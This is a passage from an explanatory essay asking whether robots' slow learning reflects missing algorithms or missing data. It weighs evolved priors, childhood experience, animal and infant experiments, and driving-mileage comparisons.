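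A lower limit exists only under stricter conditions. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, so if a task required a million bits that the learner could not guess, learning it from such answers would take at least a million of them. Animals gain much less than one bit at a time. The mouse in the labyrinth gained about 0.005 bits per turning decision and made 2,000 decisions an hour, so it would need about 100,000 hours, or 11 years, to acquire a million bits. A mouse lives for about two years. This is only a rough guide to what learning from rewards alone could achieve, because sight and touch supply far more information than a choice of turns.

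### How fast selection accumulates information

Evolution also takes time to add useful bits to the genome. Suppose a pair of animals has eight young, two of which survive to breed. If survival depended only on genes, selection would keep one in four, which would add two bits per generation. Accidents and disease kill partly at random, so the real figure is lower.

In a 1961 paper, the geneticist Motoo Kimura used the number of deaths that selection requires to estimate how fast it can add information to the genome. He arrived at about 0.3 bits per generation, or some 100 million bits over the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. That is about 12 megabytes, less than 2% of what the human genome could hold. David MacKay's textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003) gives a much higher ceiling for species that reproduce sexually, because mixing genes lets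 selection act on many variants at once. In MacKay's idealised model, the rate can approach the square root of the genome's size in bits, which would be 10,000 bits per generation for 100 million relevant bits.

The estimates differ by more than four orders of magnitude, so neither deserves much weight. But evolution could matter even if the lower one is right. If 1% of Kimura's 100 million bits concerned movement, an animal would inherit the million bits in the example above. The 1% is an assumption, since no one has measured how much of the genome affects motor skill.

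The estimates also show that evolution was very sample-inefficient. Zador points to the life experiences of "quadrillions of individuals", but those experiences shaped the genome only through a crude signal, the number of offspring each animal left. Most of what those animals saw and felt left no trace in their descendants, so it would be a mistake to add up their hours and compare the total with a robot dataset.

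### What the genes can carry

The most general form of inherited structure is a set of rules for wiring the brain. Zador notes that the visual and auditory areas of the cortex have very similar wiring, which suggests that the genome specifies one basic circuit and repeats it with variations. Such rules can prepare an animal to learn without fixing what it learns. For example, when rat pups first explore outside the nest, a map of the unfamiliar space forms in their hippocampus at once.

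Genes can also shape specific, complicated motor behaviour. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different length and complexity. When researchers gave pups of one species to foster mothers of the other, the pups grew up to dig like their biological parents. The foster mothers could not have taught them this design, so the result is strong evidence that genes influence how the mice dig.

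Walking depends on rhythm-producing circuits in the spinal cord called central pattern generators, and *Emergence of Different Gaits in Infancy* reviews the evidence. In the 1960s, researchers disconnected the upper brain of cats, put them on a treadmill and electrically stimulated one region of the brainstem. As the stimulation increased, the cats went from a slow walk to a trot and then a gallop. This single signal varied only in strength, so the coordination of the legs must have come from lower down. In dogs, humans and several other species, four basic bursts of muscle activity, each with its own timing, account for about 90% of the variation in muscle activity during a step.

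The cat experiment shows where the pattern is, but newborns provide better evidence of how it got there. Human newborns held upright make irregular steps while supporting about 30% of their weight. These steps lack the adult's heel-to-toe roll and the two separate peaks of force that go with it, but their muscle patterns survive into adult walking, where the nervous system recombines them. Chicks can run almost as well as adults without having to learn. According to *Development of Locomotor-Related Movements in Early Infancy*, researchers can partly reconstruct an infant's stepping from the muscle patterns of its spontaneous movements, and the reconstruction improves as the infant gets older. Kicks before birth may help to tune the circuits involved, so an ability present at birth need not be entirely genetic. Even so, a policy that learns to control a robot's joints from scratch has to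 discover coordination that a newborn largely has already.

Another possibility is that evolution mainly supplied the goals of learning. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher whom Patel interviewed, suggested that the loss functions were evolution's more important discovery. Hunger and pain are examples of inherited goals, and curiosity may be another. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* considers curiosity the best-supported case. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a beginner almost never scores, so a program that learns only from the score gets almost no feedback. Agent57, a program that also rewarded itself for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score in that game and in 56 others. This is evidence that curiosity helps a learner explore, but hardly evidence of human-like efficiency, because Agent57 needed tens of billions of frames of play.

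Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a related suggestion in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*. He thinks emotions may be part of a built-in sense of whether things are going well, which lets a person learn before the final result arrives. He recalled reading about a person who lost all emotion after brain damage and could still talk fluently and solve puzzles, but took hours to choose socks and made terrible financial decisions. This is one case told from memory, so it can only illustrate the idea.

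Inherited rewards would be the most convenient explanation for roboticists, because a reward can be a few lines of code. The staged rewards in *DayDreamer*, for example, helped a robot learn to walk in an hour. But *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* warns that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to tune animals' rewards, and that the less obvious parts may be hard to rediscover. According to the essay, Byrnes doubts that rewards account for most of the sample efficiency gap.

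### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a short description can produce a network that works before it has learned anything. They used a large artificial network to stand for the brain and do the task, and a much smaller one to stand for the genome. Each neuron in the large network has a label made of ones and zeros. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them, so it can set all of the large network's connections one pair at a time.

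The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task and adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting connections. They then rebuilt the large network from the small one and repeated the cycle, 500 times for handwritten digits. They tested how well a freshly rebuilt network performed with no further training.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Compression | Score before further training | Fully trained score |
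|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Playing the video game *BeamRider* | 3.3 million | 492-fold | Nearly the trained level | Not a percentage |
| Running as a simulated cheetah | Not given | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained level | Not a percentage |

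An untrained network would recognise about 10% of the digits or photographs by chance. When the researchers shuffled the connections that the small network produced, digit recognition fell to chance, so the success depended on the specific wiring and not just on connections of roughly the right size.

The results support the view that a small genome can encode a lot of skill. On the photographs, however, the rebuilt networks started higher than networks with random connections but then improved along the same curve. They needed less data to reach a given level only because they started further along it. This is better sample efficiency by our definition, but it comes from the prior, and the learning algorithm is unchanged.

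The inherited structure helps with some new tasks but not others. A network built for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with a random start. A network built for photographs learned to read house numbers in one pass through the training images, while a network with a random start needed about twenty. It did as well as a network that had inherited every trained parameter, although it had inherited 92 times fewer. When the researchers passed on only the first layer, the compressed version learned faster than the uncompressed one, reaching 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes instead of 4.8.

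Of these tests, the closest to robotics used a simulated two-legged cheetah. Ordinary training often produced a cheetah that slid along on its chin or back, which scored well but would be useless in an animal. Cheetahs built from the compressed description ran normally from the first attempt. When gravity increased by 50%, they did poorly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts, much faster than cheetahs that had inherited the full set of trained parameters. The shorter description left less room for tricks that worked only under the old conditions.

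The compression for running was under fivefold, though performance fell only modestly beyond that. The human brain would need a factor of at least 24,000. Larger networks may compress further, but this experiment does not show that for movement. The method also has an advantage over evolution, because what the large network learns in one generation feeds directly into the next generation's genome, while a real animal cannot pass on what it has practised. The method still needed the data, which the researchers used in the outer loop before the test began.

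### Evolving bodies in simulation

Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), in *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, studied inheritance of the body alone. They began with 576 simulated creatures, each with a head and up to ten limbs. A neural network controlled each creature and trained by reinforcement learning over a lifetime of 5 million steps of interaction. The researchers repeatedly picked four creatures at random, took the one that scored best at the end of its lifetime, and made a slightly altered copy of its body. The copy started with a random controller, so it inherited no skill. A typical run tried about 4,000 bodies over some ten generations.

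Within those ten generations, the time the best creatures needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell by half. In one lineage, the eighth-generation creature matched its first-generation ancestor's final score in about 1 million steps instead of 5 million. The researchers had selected only for the final score, but the bodies that scored best were also more stable and used less energy, which made them easier to learn to control. This is an example of the Baldwin effect, in which descendants evolve to learn early in life a skill that their ancestors learned late.

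The bodies also helped with unfamiliar tasks. The researchers took the ten best bodies from each of three kinds of environment and trained them from scratch on eight new tasks, such as climbing a slope or pushing a box uphill. Bodies that had evolved on rough ground while moving a box did better than bodies that had evolved on flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. The advantage was larger when the creatures had only a fifth of the usual practice.

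These bodies take very little information to describe. Gupta and colleagues estimate that their system allows about 10^18 bodies, so specifying one takes about 60 bits. Under the Occam bound with a 1% error rate, 60 bits would correspond to about 4,000 cases, yet the lineage above saved about 4 million steps. The two counts are not directly comparable, because successive steps are not independent cases and a better body changes the problem itself. For the same reasons, we cannot judge how much an inheritance helps by its size alone.

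Finding the body took about 5,000 times as many steps as it saved, because a run of 4,000 bodies with 5 million steps each uses 20 billion steps. Animals' ancestors did this search, and each descendant benefits without repeating it. For robots, the search would run in a simulator, which would take little robot time, but the result would be only as good as the simulator's physics.

### Raising animals with almost nothing to see

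Experiments on bodies and networks show what a small inheritance can do, but not what real animals inherit. One way to find out is to control everything a newborn experiences. Chicks suit this well because they can live without a parent from the day they hatch. They also become attached to the first object they see and try to stay near it, so researchers can test without any training whether they recognise it.

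*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes 35 chicks that hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers with two screens. For a week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. In the second week, the screens showed this object beside an unfamiliar one, and the chicks recognised their own object from eleven new angles. In *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015), ten chicks saw only three still images of an object, which changed once a second. They chose the right object in 59% of trials across 27 ranges of viewpoint, where guessing would give 50%.

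Pandey and colleagues tested whether it is fair to say that a network trained on millions of photographs uses data wastefully compared with a chick that has seen one object. They built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded 10,000 images from the viewpoint of a simulated chick moving around it, and trained standard image networks on these images alone, without labels. With five different training methods, the networks scored between 68.5% and 82.6% on the chicks' recognition task. A chick that took in one new view per second would see 10,000 views in under three hours, so the chick had more visual experience than "one object" implies.

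The study also separated built-in structure from learning. Networks with no training at all scored 60.1% with ten layers and 76.1% with 34, because the way these networks connect neighbouring parts of an image already suits the visual world. Training then raised the ten-layer network's score to 88.9% with the best method, but raised the 34-layer network's score by only about four percentage points. Structure and experience could largely substitute for each other. An earlier paper, *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, 2023), found that vision transformers, which have less built-in knowledge of images, also solved the chicks' task after training on what a chick would see.

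The experiment matched the visual input of the chicks and the networks but tested them differently, which weakens the comparison. To get an answer out of a network, the researchers added a simple classifier and trained it on labelled views of both objects, usually from eleven of the twelve viewpoint ranges. The chicks got no labels. When the classifier was trained on only one range, the networks did worse, though still better than chance.

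Even with that reservation, the chick results show that an animal's speed isn't proof of a better algorithm, because known algorithms learned much of this skill from the same visual input. Some of what looks inherited may also be learned before birth. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of activity pass across its retina. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) reports that transformers trained on simulated waves of this kind developed the large-scale organisation of a newborn's visual system. If real brains do the same, genes would only have to specify how to generate the waves, which takes much less information than specifying the finished wiring. The body would then produce its own training data, as twitching limbs may do for movement.

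However, an experiment with kittens shows how much movement matters in addition to seeing. As *Rediscovering Richard Held* recounts, in 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs on a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten in each pair walked and pulled the carousel round, while the other rode in it and saw much the same things without controlling its own movement. Held and Hein then placed the kittens on a glass surface with an apparent drop beneath one side. The kittens that had walked treated the two sides differently, but those that had ridden showed no sign of telling them apart.

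Both kittens had a cat's genes and about 170 hours of similar visual input, so neither genes nor sight was enough by itself. The passenger kitten was like a policy trained only on video. Nobody has yet run the equivalent of the chick experiment for motor skill, which would mean giving a robot a newborn animal's body, sensations and movements and comparing how the two learn.

### Old skills and recent ones

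If evolution can supply a large but unknown amount of help, the best evidence for a better learning algorithm should come from skills that evolution could not have prepared the learner for. Sutskever uses this test in the same interview. He grants that there is "a pretty strong case" that evolution gave people a lot for vision, hearing and locomotion, and he also mentions dexterity. Robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of simulated training, but he thinks teaching a robot a new skill in the real world as quickly as a person learns it is far out of reach. He allows that an inherited prior could explain this difference.

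Evolution explains less well how people learn language, mathematics and coding. Selection had little or no time to prepare people for mathematics and coding in particular, yet people learn them reliably and, Sutskever argues, with far less data than models need. He takes this as a sign that people "might have just better machine learning, period". This is a reasonable inference rather than a measured result. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a critical commentary, describes his comparison of evolution with pretraining as "seat-of-the-pants speculation".

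Motor skill is the weakest evidence that robots lack algorithms rather than data, because it is the ability most likely to depend on an inherited prior. Animals have had to move around without falling over since long before there were mammals. A few million useful bits of inherited information would be enough to make an ordinary learner look exceptional, and we have no way to separate their effect from that of the learning algorithm. A foal or toddler that learns to walk quickly could therefore have an excellent algorithm and a weak prior, or a mediocre algorithm and a strong prior.

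Driving is a recent skill, but much of it relies on abilities that evolution could have shaped long before cars existed. A driver has to see where the road goes, judge how fast other things are approaching and steer a moving body past them, and running animals have always faced these problems. A defender of the algorithm explanation can reply that tool use is recent too, and that people have driven cars for only about five generations, far too short a time for selection to have produced good drivers. Sutskever, however, makes the same point about vision. As a five-year-old who loved cars, he could already recognise them well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life at home and had seen little variety. He suggests that evolution may explain this too. The new parts of driving, such as the pedals and the rules of the road, are mostly things an instructor can explain.

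Tools as a class are old. The oldest known stone tools date from about 3.3 million years ago, or roughly 130,000 human generations. At Kimura's slow rate, evolution could have accumulated about 40,000 bits in that time. If all of them concerned tool handling, they would lower the Occam bound by nearly 3 million cases at a 1% error rate. A remote-controlled robot arm is new, but the hand that works its controls and the brain's ability to guide that hand are much older.

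Skills that are both recent and a poor fit for old abilities would make a better test, and people and animals tend to learn those slowly, as the golfers and the rats with the lever did. We would expect this pattern if inherited structure accounted for much of the fast learning, but a lifetime of earlier practice would also produce it.

Sutskever's examples are open to a similar objection. Mathematics is new, but people learn it through language and diagrams, which may draw on older abilities. Zador suggests that language and reasoning, which appeared very late, may have been fairly easy for evolution to add once the older sensory and motor abilities existed. As far as anyone knows, the human brain uses no basic principles that a mouse's brain lacks. If so, a prior that evolved for one purpose can speed up learning for another, and inheritance still plays a role in recent skills, though a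 smaller one. The example of mathematics does support the view that the human advantage is general, since genes could hardly contain anything specific to algebra.

A defender of the original argument could therefore apply the evidence from mathematics that a better learner is possible to robots. That is fair, but the argument would then no longer rely on the foal and the toddler, and the evidence from mathematics doesn't show how much data a better learner would save on physical skills.

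The capacity calculation also partly supports the defender's case. Whatever evolution contributed has to fit into 775 megabytes, together with the instructions for building the rest of the body. On the code reading, which counts anything a programmer could write down without robot data as an algorithm, an inheritance of that size would qualify even if it consisted entirely of priors. But a short program can be very hard to find. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years, and whether automated search could do the same work more efficiently depends on how well it can test its candidates.

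## Could a lifetime of experience supply it?

A second reply to the argument about algorithms is that an adult's new skill rests on years of seeing, touching and moving. Premise 1 covers only marginal data, so it leaves out this experience. People must learn some things after birth, such as the layout of a kitchen or the feel of a particular car's brakes, because a genome cannot contain them.

For the reply to work, childhood has to supply a great deal of experience, and that experience has to make later learning cheaper.

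### How much a child sees

The best-known estimate of a child's experience comes from slides that the AI researcher Yann LeCun presented at Harvard in 2024. He assumed that the two optic nerves have 2 million fibres between them, each carrying 10 bytes a second. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, so the total is about 1,150 terabytes. He took a language model's training text to be 10^13 tokens at two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. By this estimate, the child has received about 57 times as much data as the model. At the same rate, a twelve-year-old would have received about 170 times as much.

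The 2026 essay that drew Byrnes's comments reworks this calculation. The biggest correction is to the rate per fibre, which LeCun had assumed was 80 bits a second. Koch and colleagues recorded nerve cells from guinea-pig retinas in 2006, and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibres, or 10 bits a second per fibre. The two eyes also see largely the same scene, so the second eye adds perhaps 20% to the information from the first. With both changes, the total rate falls from 160 million to 12 million bits a second. At that rate, a twelve-year-old has received 300 terabytes over about 200 million waking seconds.

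The largest text corpora for open models now hold up to 4 × 10^13 tokens, or 80 terabytes at 16 bits a token. But a reader can guess much of any text from what came before it. If each character carries about one bit of new information and a token is about four characters, the corpus contains only about 20 terabytes of information.

| Assumptions | Child's vision by age 12 | Text corpus | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
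| LeCun's figures throughout | 3,450 TB | 20 TB | about 170 |
| LeCun's rate for the eye, 2026 text as stored | 3,450 TB | 80 TB | about 43 |
| Corrected rate for the eye, 2026 text as stored | 300 TB | 80 TB | about 4 |
| Corrected rate for the eye, information in 2026 text | 300 TB | 20 TB | about 15 |

The essay favors the last row, but that row removes the redundancy from the text and leaves much of it in the visual data. The retina compresses what it sends, but it does not remove the repetition when a child looks at the same cup again a minute later.

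Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, estimate that a baby sees one new object every 10 seconds for ten waking hours a day, or 1.3 million objects in the first year. At the corrected rate, the baby's eyes would deliver about 20 terabytes in that year, as much information as the whole text corpus. Each object would then account for some 15 megabytes, far more than is needed to describe a cup. (A newborn's sight is blurred, so the true figure for the first months is lower.) Nobody has measured what fraction of a child's visual stream is useful. If it is a fifteenth, a twelve-year-old has received as much useful information as the corpus contains. If it is a hundredth, the corpus contains much more.

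Patel's June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a person senses tens to hundreds of billions of tokens between birth and adulthood. A hundred billion tokens over eighteen years is about 260 a second, whereas the corrected figure for the optic nerve is 750,000 a second at 16 bits each. By Patel's count, the largest text corpus holds 400 times as much as a person senses by adulthood, while the other essay's count has a child taking in 15 times as much as the corpus holds. The two counts differ by a factor of several thousand because they rest on different assumptions about how much of the signal from the eyes a learner can use.

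A child's data may also be better than its volume suggests, because the child helps choose it. *Baby Geniuses* (Oppenheimer, 2026) describes the work of Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, who fits toddlers and their parents with head-mounted cameras that track where they look. When parents and toddlers looked at a picture book together, the toddlers learned words more efficiently if they did the pointing themselves. Yu's group also trained image-recognition models on the recordings, and the models learned better from the toddlers' view than from the parents'. A toddler can pick up a toy and keep looking at it until it makes sense, whereas a policy trained on someone else's video cannot choose what it sees.

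The order of a learner's experience seems to matter less, at least for language. Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge train language models on about as many words as a child hears, and planned curricula have brought little improvement.

### Infancy as pretraining

Cusack and colleagues propose that infants spend their helpless months doing what AI developers call pretraining. A baby that cannot walk for a year is at risk and burdens its parents, so the delay needs an explanation. A human newborn's brain is not especially immature for a mammal's, which counts against the traditional explanation that human babies are born with immature brains because the mother's pelvis is narrow or because she cannot supply enough energy for a longer pregnancy. Scans show that a newborn's main brain connections resemble an adult's, and that touching different limbs activates different places in the cortex, even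 in premature babies. Between two and nine months, parts of the visual system begin to respond selectively to faces, places and bodies. Cusack and colleagues conclude that infants are already learning a great deal, although little of it shows in their behavior.

They compare this with how developers build a foundation model, a large network that learns from unlabelled data and later adapts to many tasks. The usual method is self-supervised learning, in which the network learns to predict some parts of the data from other parts. An infant knows too few words before eight months to learn from labels, and controls too few actions to learn much by trial and error, but its senses work from birth. On their account, the infant first builds internal representations that are not yet connected to words or actions, and connecting them later takes little practice.

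They suggest several ways to test this. Additional brain regions, such as the frontal lobes for choosing actions, should become involved after the helpless period. Researchers could also show the same pictures to infants and artificial networks and compare which pairs each treats as similar. The infants' responses should at first match those of networks that learned without labels. Species with longer helpless periods should also develop visual features that other species lack. The evidence on this last point is so far unfavourable, because macaques have a much shorter helpless period than people but seem to represent what they see in much the same way.

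The case is weaker for movement than for vision. Cusack and colleagues cite simulated agents that first learned by watching without acting, and could then adapt to many different movement tasks. But infants kick, reach and later take millions of practice steps, and the kittens that only rode the carousel watched for weeks without learning anything useful about drops. Growth may also explain much of the delay, and Cusack and colleagues accept that walking on two legs and rapid brain growth in the first two years could account for some of it.

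If the proposal is right, it favours the view that robots lack data rather than algorithms. Before needing any particular skill, the infant would be learning from a large and varied stream of experience, using a kind of learning that engineers already have.

### Playing a game without its familiar cues

Adults use what they already know when they start something new. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a simple game, played without instructions, in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, fetches a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew the game to remove one kind of familiar cue at a time, and in some versions changed how the controls or the physics worked. The layout, the goal and the shortest route stayed the same. A different group of 120 people,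 recruited online, played each version.

| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures that disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the creature | 6.1 | 13.7 |
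| Disguised platforms and ladders, no two of which look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks everywhere, most of them decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Rotating the game so that things fell sideways raised the time to about three minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys. In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and the door were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first.

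With all the visual cues hidden, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Since they also stopped anyone still playing at 30 minutes, the average of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty.

Dubey and colleagues ran a learning program as a control, on a smaller game it could solve. People finished the small game in about 3,000 key presses, and in 6,500 after the researchers changed its textures. The program, which rewarded itself for reaching surprising situations, needed about 4 million for either version. Hiding what the objects were did not slow it, so the redrawn games were probably not harder in themselves. The program took about twice as long only when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. The researchers attributed this to the design of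 its network, which builds in the assumption that similar patches of an image mean similar things.

So existing knowledge explains a large part of human speed, but not all of it. In the large game, hiding the visual cues made people about eleven times slower. If the same factor applied to the small game, people would still need about a hundred times fewer key presses than the program. That remainder could reflect a better learning algorithm or the priors that the masking left in place, since players still knew that objects fall, that the left arrow usually moves a figure left, and that games have a goal. The researchers also built a version with reversed gravity and shuffled keys, and found it extremely hard to finish even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. The program is also old. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that plans ahead with a learned world model, outscored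 the standard human result on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each.

Strong priors can also mislead. In another small game, the screen showed a robot and a princess, with rewards hidden in the empty space between and around them. All 30 human players headed straight for the princess, and reaching her ended the game. A program that pressed keys at random collected almost four times as much reward.

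The experiment cannot separate inherited priors from learned ones, because every player was an adult who had both. Some of the knowledge is certainly learned, since no gene specifies that keys open doors or what an arrow key does. The most valuable cue was also the most general, that a distinct object is worth investigating. Infants seem to have a basic notion of objects by two months and begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, but they recognise individual objects quickly only at around 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues point out that this order roughly matches the importance of the cues in their game. But an early start does not show that the knowledge is innate, because a two-month-old has had hundreds of waking hours to learn about objects. Separating innate from learned knowledge would take something like the chick experiments, which nobody can run on children.

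### Sixteen years and twenty hours

Driving has the best numbers on both sides of the comparison. Patel estimated that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much experience as a sixteen-year-old's 93,000 waking hours, to which 20 hours of lessons add almost nothing. The companies publish distances rather than hours, so to check the estimate, the table below converts them to hours at an assumed average speed of 30 miles an hour.

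Waymo's figure is the clearest, at 271.3 million miles through June 2026 with no human driver, counting trips with and without passengers. Tesla's depends on what we count. Its robotaxis had driven 1 million miles without a supervisor by early September, according to the company's announcement, covered in Dow's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (2026). By 2 December, Tesla was claiming 10 million autonomous miles, though it is unclear whether these include supervised trips or testing, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Customers' cars have covered much more, with the owner watching the road. Electrek reported in May that this total had passed 10 billion miles, and Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) plots it on a scale that runs to 12 billion. The newest figure is more than 27.5 billion kilometres, or about 17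 billion miles, from 新浪汽车's *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里。* (2026). It covers "driver assistance" worldwide, which may include simpler features.

| Miles counted | Distance (miles) | Hours at 30 mph | Ratio to 93,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxis with no supervisor, September 2026 | 1 million | 33,000 | 0.4 |
| Tesla robotaxis, all "autonomous" miles, December 2026 | 10 million | 330,000 | 4 |
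| Waymo with no human driver, June 2026 | 271 million | 9 million | 97 |
| Tesla customers' cars, supervised, May 2026 | 10 billion | 330 million | 3,600 |
| Tesla driver assistance worldwide, November 2026 | 17 billion | 570 million | 6,100 |

Patel's figure of three to four orders of magnitude therefore fits Tesla's customer fleet. Waymo's ratio is about two orders of magnitude. It would be 145 if its cars averaged 20 miles an hour in city traffic instead of 30. If we counted only the 20 hours of lessons, Waymo's ratio would be about 450,000.

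None of these figures is the amount of data that trained a driving policy. A car carrying passengers is mostly using what it has already learned, and many of its miles are uneventful repeats of earlier ones, so a company might train on only a small selection of them. But the published totals also leave out other experience. Waymo trains in simulation too, on billions of virtual miles, and its total excludes miles with a human at the wheel. According to Tesla's safety page, owners drive their Teslas by hand for more than 30 billion miles a year in the United States. That is about a billion hours of driving a year that could supply examples for imitation learning. Without knowing what data the companies train their policies on, we can't say whether the true ratio is in the tens or the tens of thousands.

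The table also compares learners with different levels of skill, but sample efficiency is defined for a given level. Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it adjusts the human figure for where its cars drive and for injuries not reported to the police. The human average comes mostly from people with years of driving experience, whereas a teenager with 20 hours of lessons has driven perhaps 600 miles. If we count all of the roughly 234,000 hours a forty-year-old has been awake, Waymo's ratio falls to 39, and its cars still have fewer injury crashes per mile.

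Some of the miles also serve to show that the cars are safe. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury per million miles, or one every 4.8 million miles. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's claim that 220 million miles equal more than 250 human lifetimes of driving, so a lifetime is at most 880,000 miles. Showing that a car has fewer serious crashes than people do therefore takes many lifetimes of driving, even if the car learns nothing from them. Teenagers don't need this evidence to get a licence, because we assume that new drivers resemble the drivers we already know.

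Counting childhood experience therefore makes the driving gap far smaller, but probably does not close it. The 93,000 hours also include many activities that have little to do with driving, such as school lessons and meals. If only a tenth of those hours were relevant, every ratio in the table would be ten times higher.

### People who cannot see or hear

Patel answers the whole reply by arguing that people who lack most of this sensory data are just as intelligent. Blind people and deaf people may lack skills that depend directly on the missing sense, but they reason, plan and learn as well as anyone else. Deaf people who sign and read develop these abilities with far fewer words than the 200 million he estimates a hearing person takes in. Byrnes makes the same observation. He estimates that vision supplies more than 99% of the data that reaches the brain, and vision and hearing together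 more than 99.5%, though he warns that he had not checked the figures and that people dispute how to calculate them.

If Byrnes's percentages are right, a deafblind twelve-year-old has received less than 2 terabytes, under a tenth of the information in the text corpus. Yet such a child can learn language and go on to university. That would be very hard to explain if people learned quickly mainly because they had received so many bits.

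The weak point in the argument from volume is how much information comes from the other senses. The essay Byrnes was answering includes a guess that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of limb position might together double the total from vision. If so, a blind child would still receive many times the information in the text corpus, and the argument would lose most of its force. Blind people also learn about the visible world from sighted people's descriptions. Many deafblind people could see or hear as infants, during the months that Cusack and colleagues consider most important.

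For robots, it matters more which senses blind and deafblind people still have. A person who has never seen a cup can still pick it up, feel it slip and tighten their grip. Blind and deafblind people have years of this kind of experience, in which they feel the results of their movements as they make them. Their abilities are therefore good evidence that skilled handling doesn't require vast amounts of video, but not that it is possible without touch and movement. Video of other people leaves out both, and operators who cannot feel the object struggle to record them. Robots may need fewer hours of experience than the visual totals suggest, but still lack enough experience that includes touch and movement.

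### Giving a machine eighteen years

Byrnes accepts that a teenager's childhood is part of the training, so in his thought experiment the machine gets a virtual childhood before its thirty hours in a real car. He is sure that no known algorithm would then drive as well as a person. If he is right, the shortfall would have to lie in the learner, because the machine and the teenager would have had roughly equal experience.

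He rejects two possible excuses for why no company has done this: that the network would be too large for a car's computer and that the training would cost too much. The inference from what companies have not done is reasonable but indirect. A company that already owns a fleet has little reason to spend heavily on an experiment that might fail. Childhood in a virtual world is also a poor substitute for childhood in a body, so a failure could come from the quality of the eighteen years of experience.

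A respondent told Byrnes there was about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person, given some two years of varied real driving and a few ordinary refinements. Two years of continuous driving is 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times Byrnes's thirty. Even by this optimistic estimate, today's algorithms need far more driving than a teenager does. The respondent also agreed that some ideas are still missing, especially about how to train a world model whose knowledge carries over to new situations.

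General-purpose models now provide a partial test. OpenAI's public summary for GPT-6 Astra lists more than a million hours of video, about eleven times the waking hours of a sixteen-year-old. Its successor succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with the simulated humanoid, whereas Byrnes's argument might lead one to expect complete failure, although few of the successes involved delicate handling. The comparison with a person is unequal, however, because Astra also trained on at least 50,000 times as much text as a person takes in by adulthood, and possibly on private robot recordings. The equivalent test for driving would give such a model thirty hours at the wheel and compare it with a learner driver on the same roads.

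The teenager in Byrnes's thought experiment began those eighteen years with a human genome, whereas the machine would begin with whatever its programmers wrote. If every known algorithm failed, that would be good evidence for premise 3, but we still would not know whether the machine needed a better learning rule or a better starting point.

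## What is left once priors are counted: a better algorithm, a bigger brain or a better body?

Inherited structure and childhood experience account for much of the gap between people and robots, but probably not all of it. In the redrawn video game, people would probably still have needed far fewer key presses than the learning program, even without their familiar cues. The rest of the gap could come from a better learning algorithm, a bigger brain or a better body.

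### Practice inside a world model

Learning without a world model can take an enormous amount of practice. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, trained on about 18 years of recorded human games and then on about 13,300 years of games against itself, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. A person can become competitive in less than a year of play.

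*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, a program that does most of its trial and error in its own predictions.

1. The program plays and stores every image, action and reward.
2. It trains a world model on the stored play. One network compresses each image into a short code, and another predicts the next code from the earlier ones and the chosen action. Other networks predict the reward, predict whether the game will end, and rebuild the image from the code, so that the code has to keep what the image contained.
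3. It picks a stored moment and continues it in imagination for up to 16 steps. At each step the policy chooses an action and the world model predicts the result.
4. A network called the critic estimates how much reward will follow each imagined state, including reward beyond the last imagined step. Training then makes actions that did better than the critic expected more likely.
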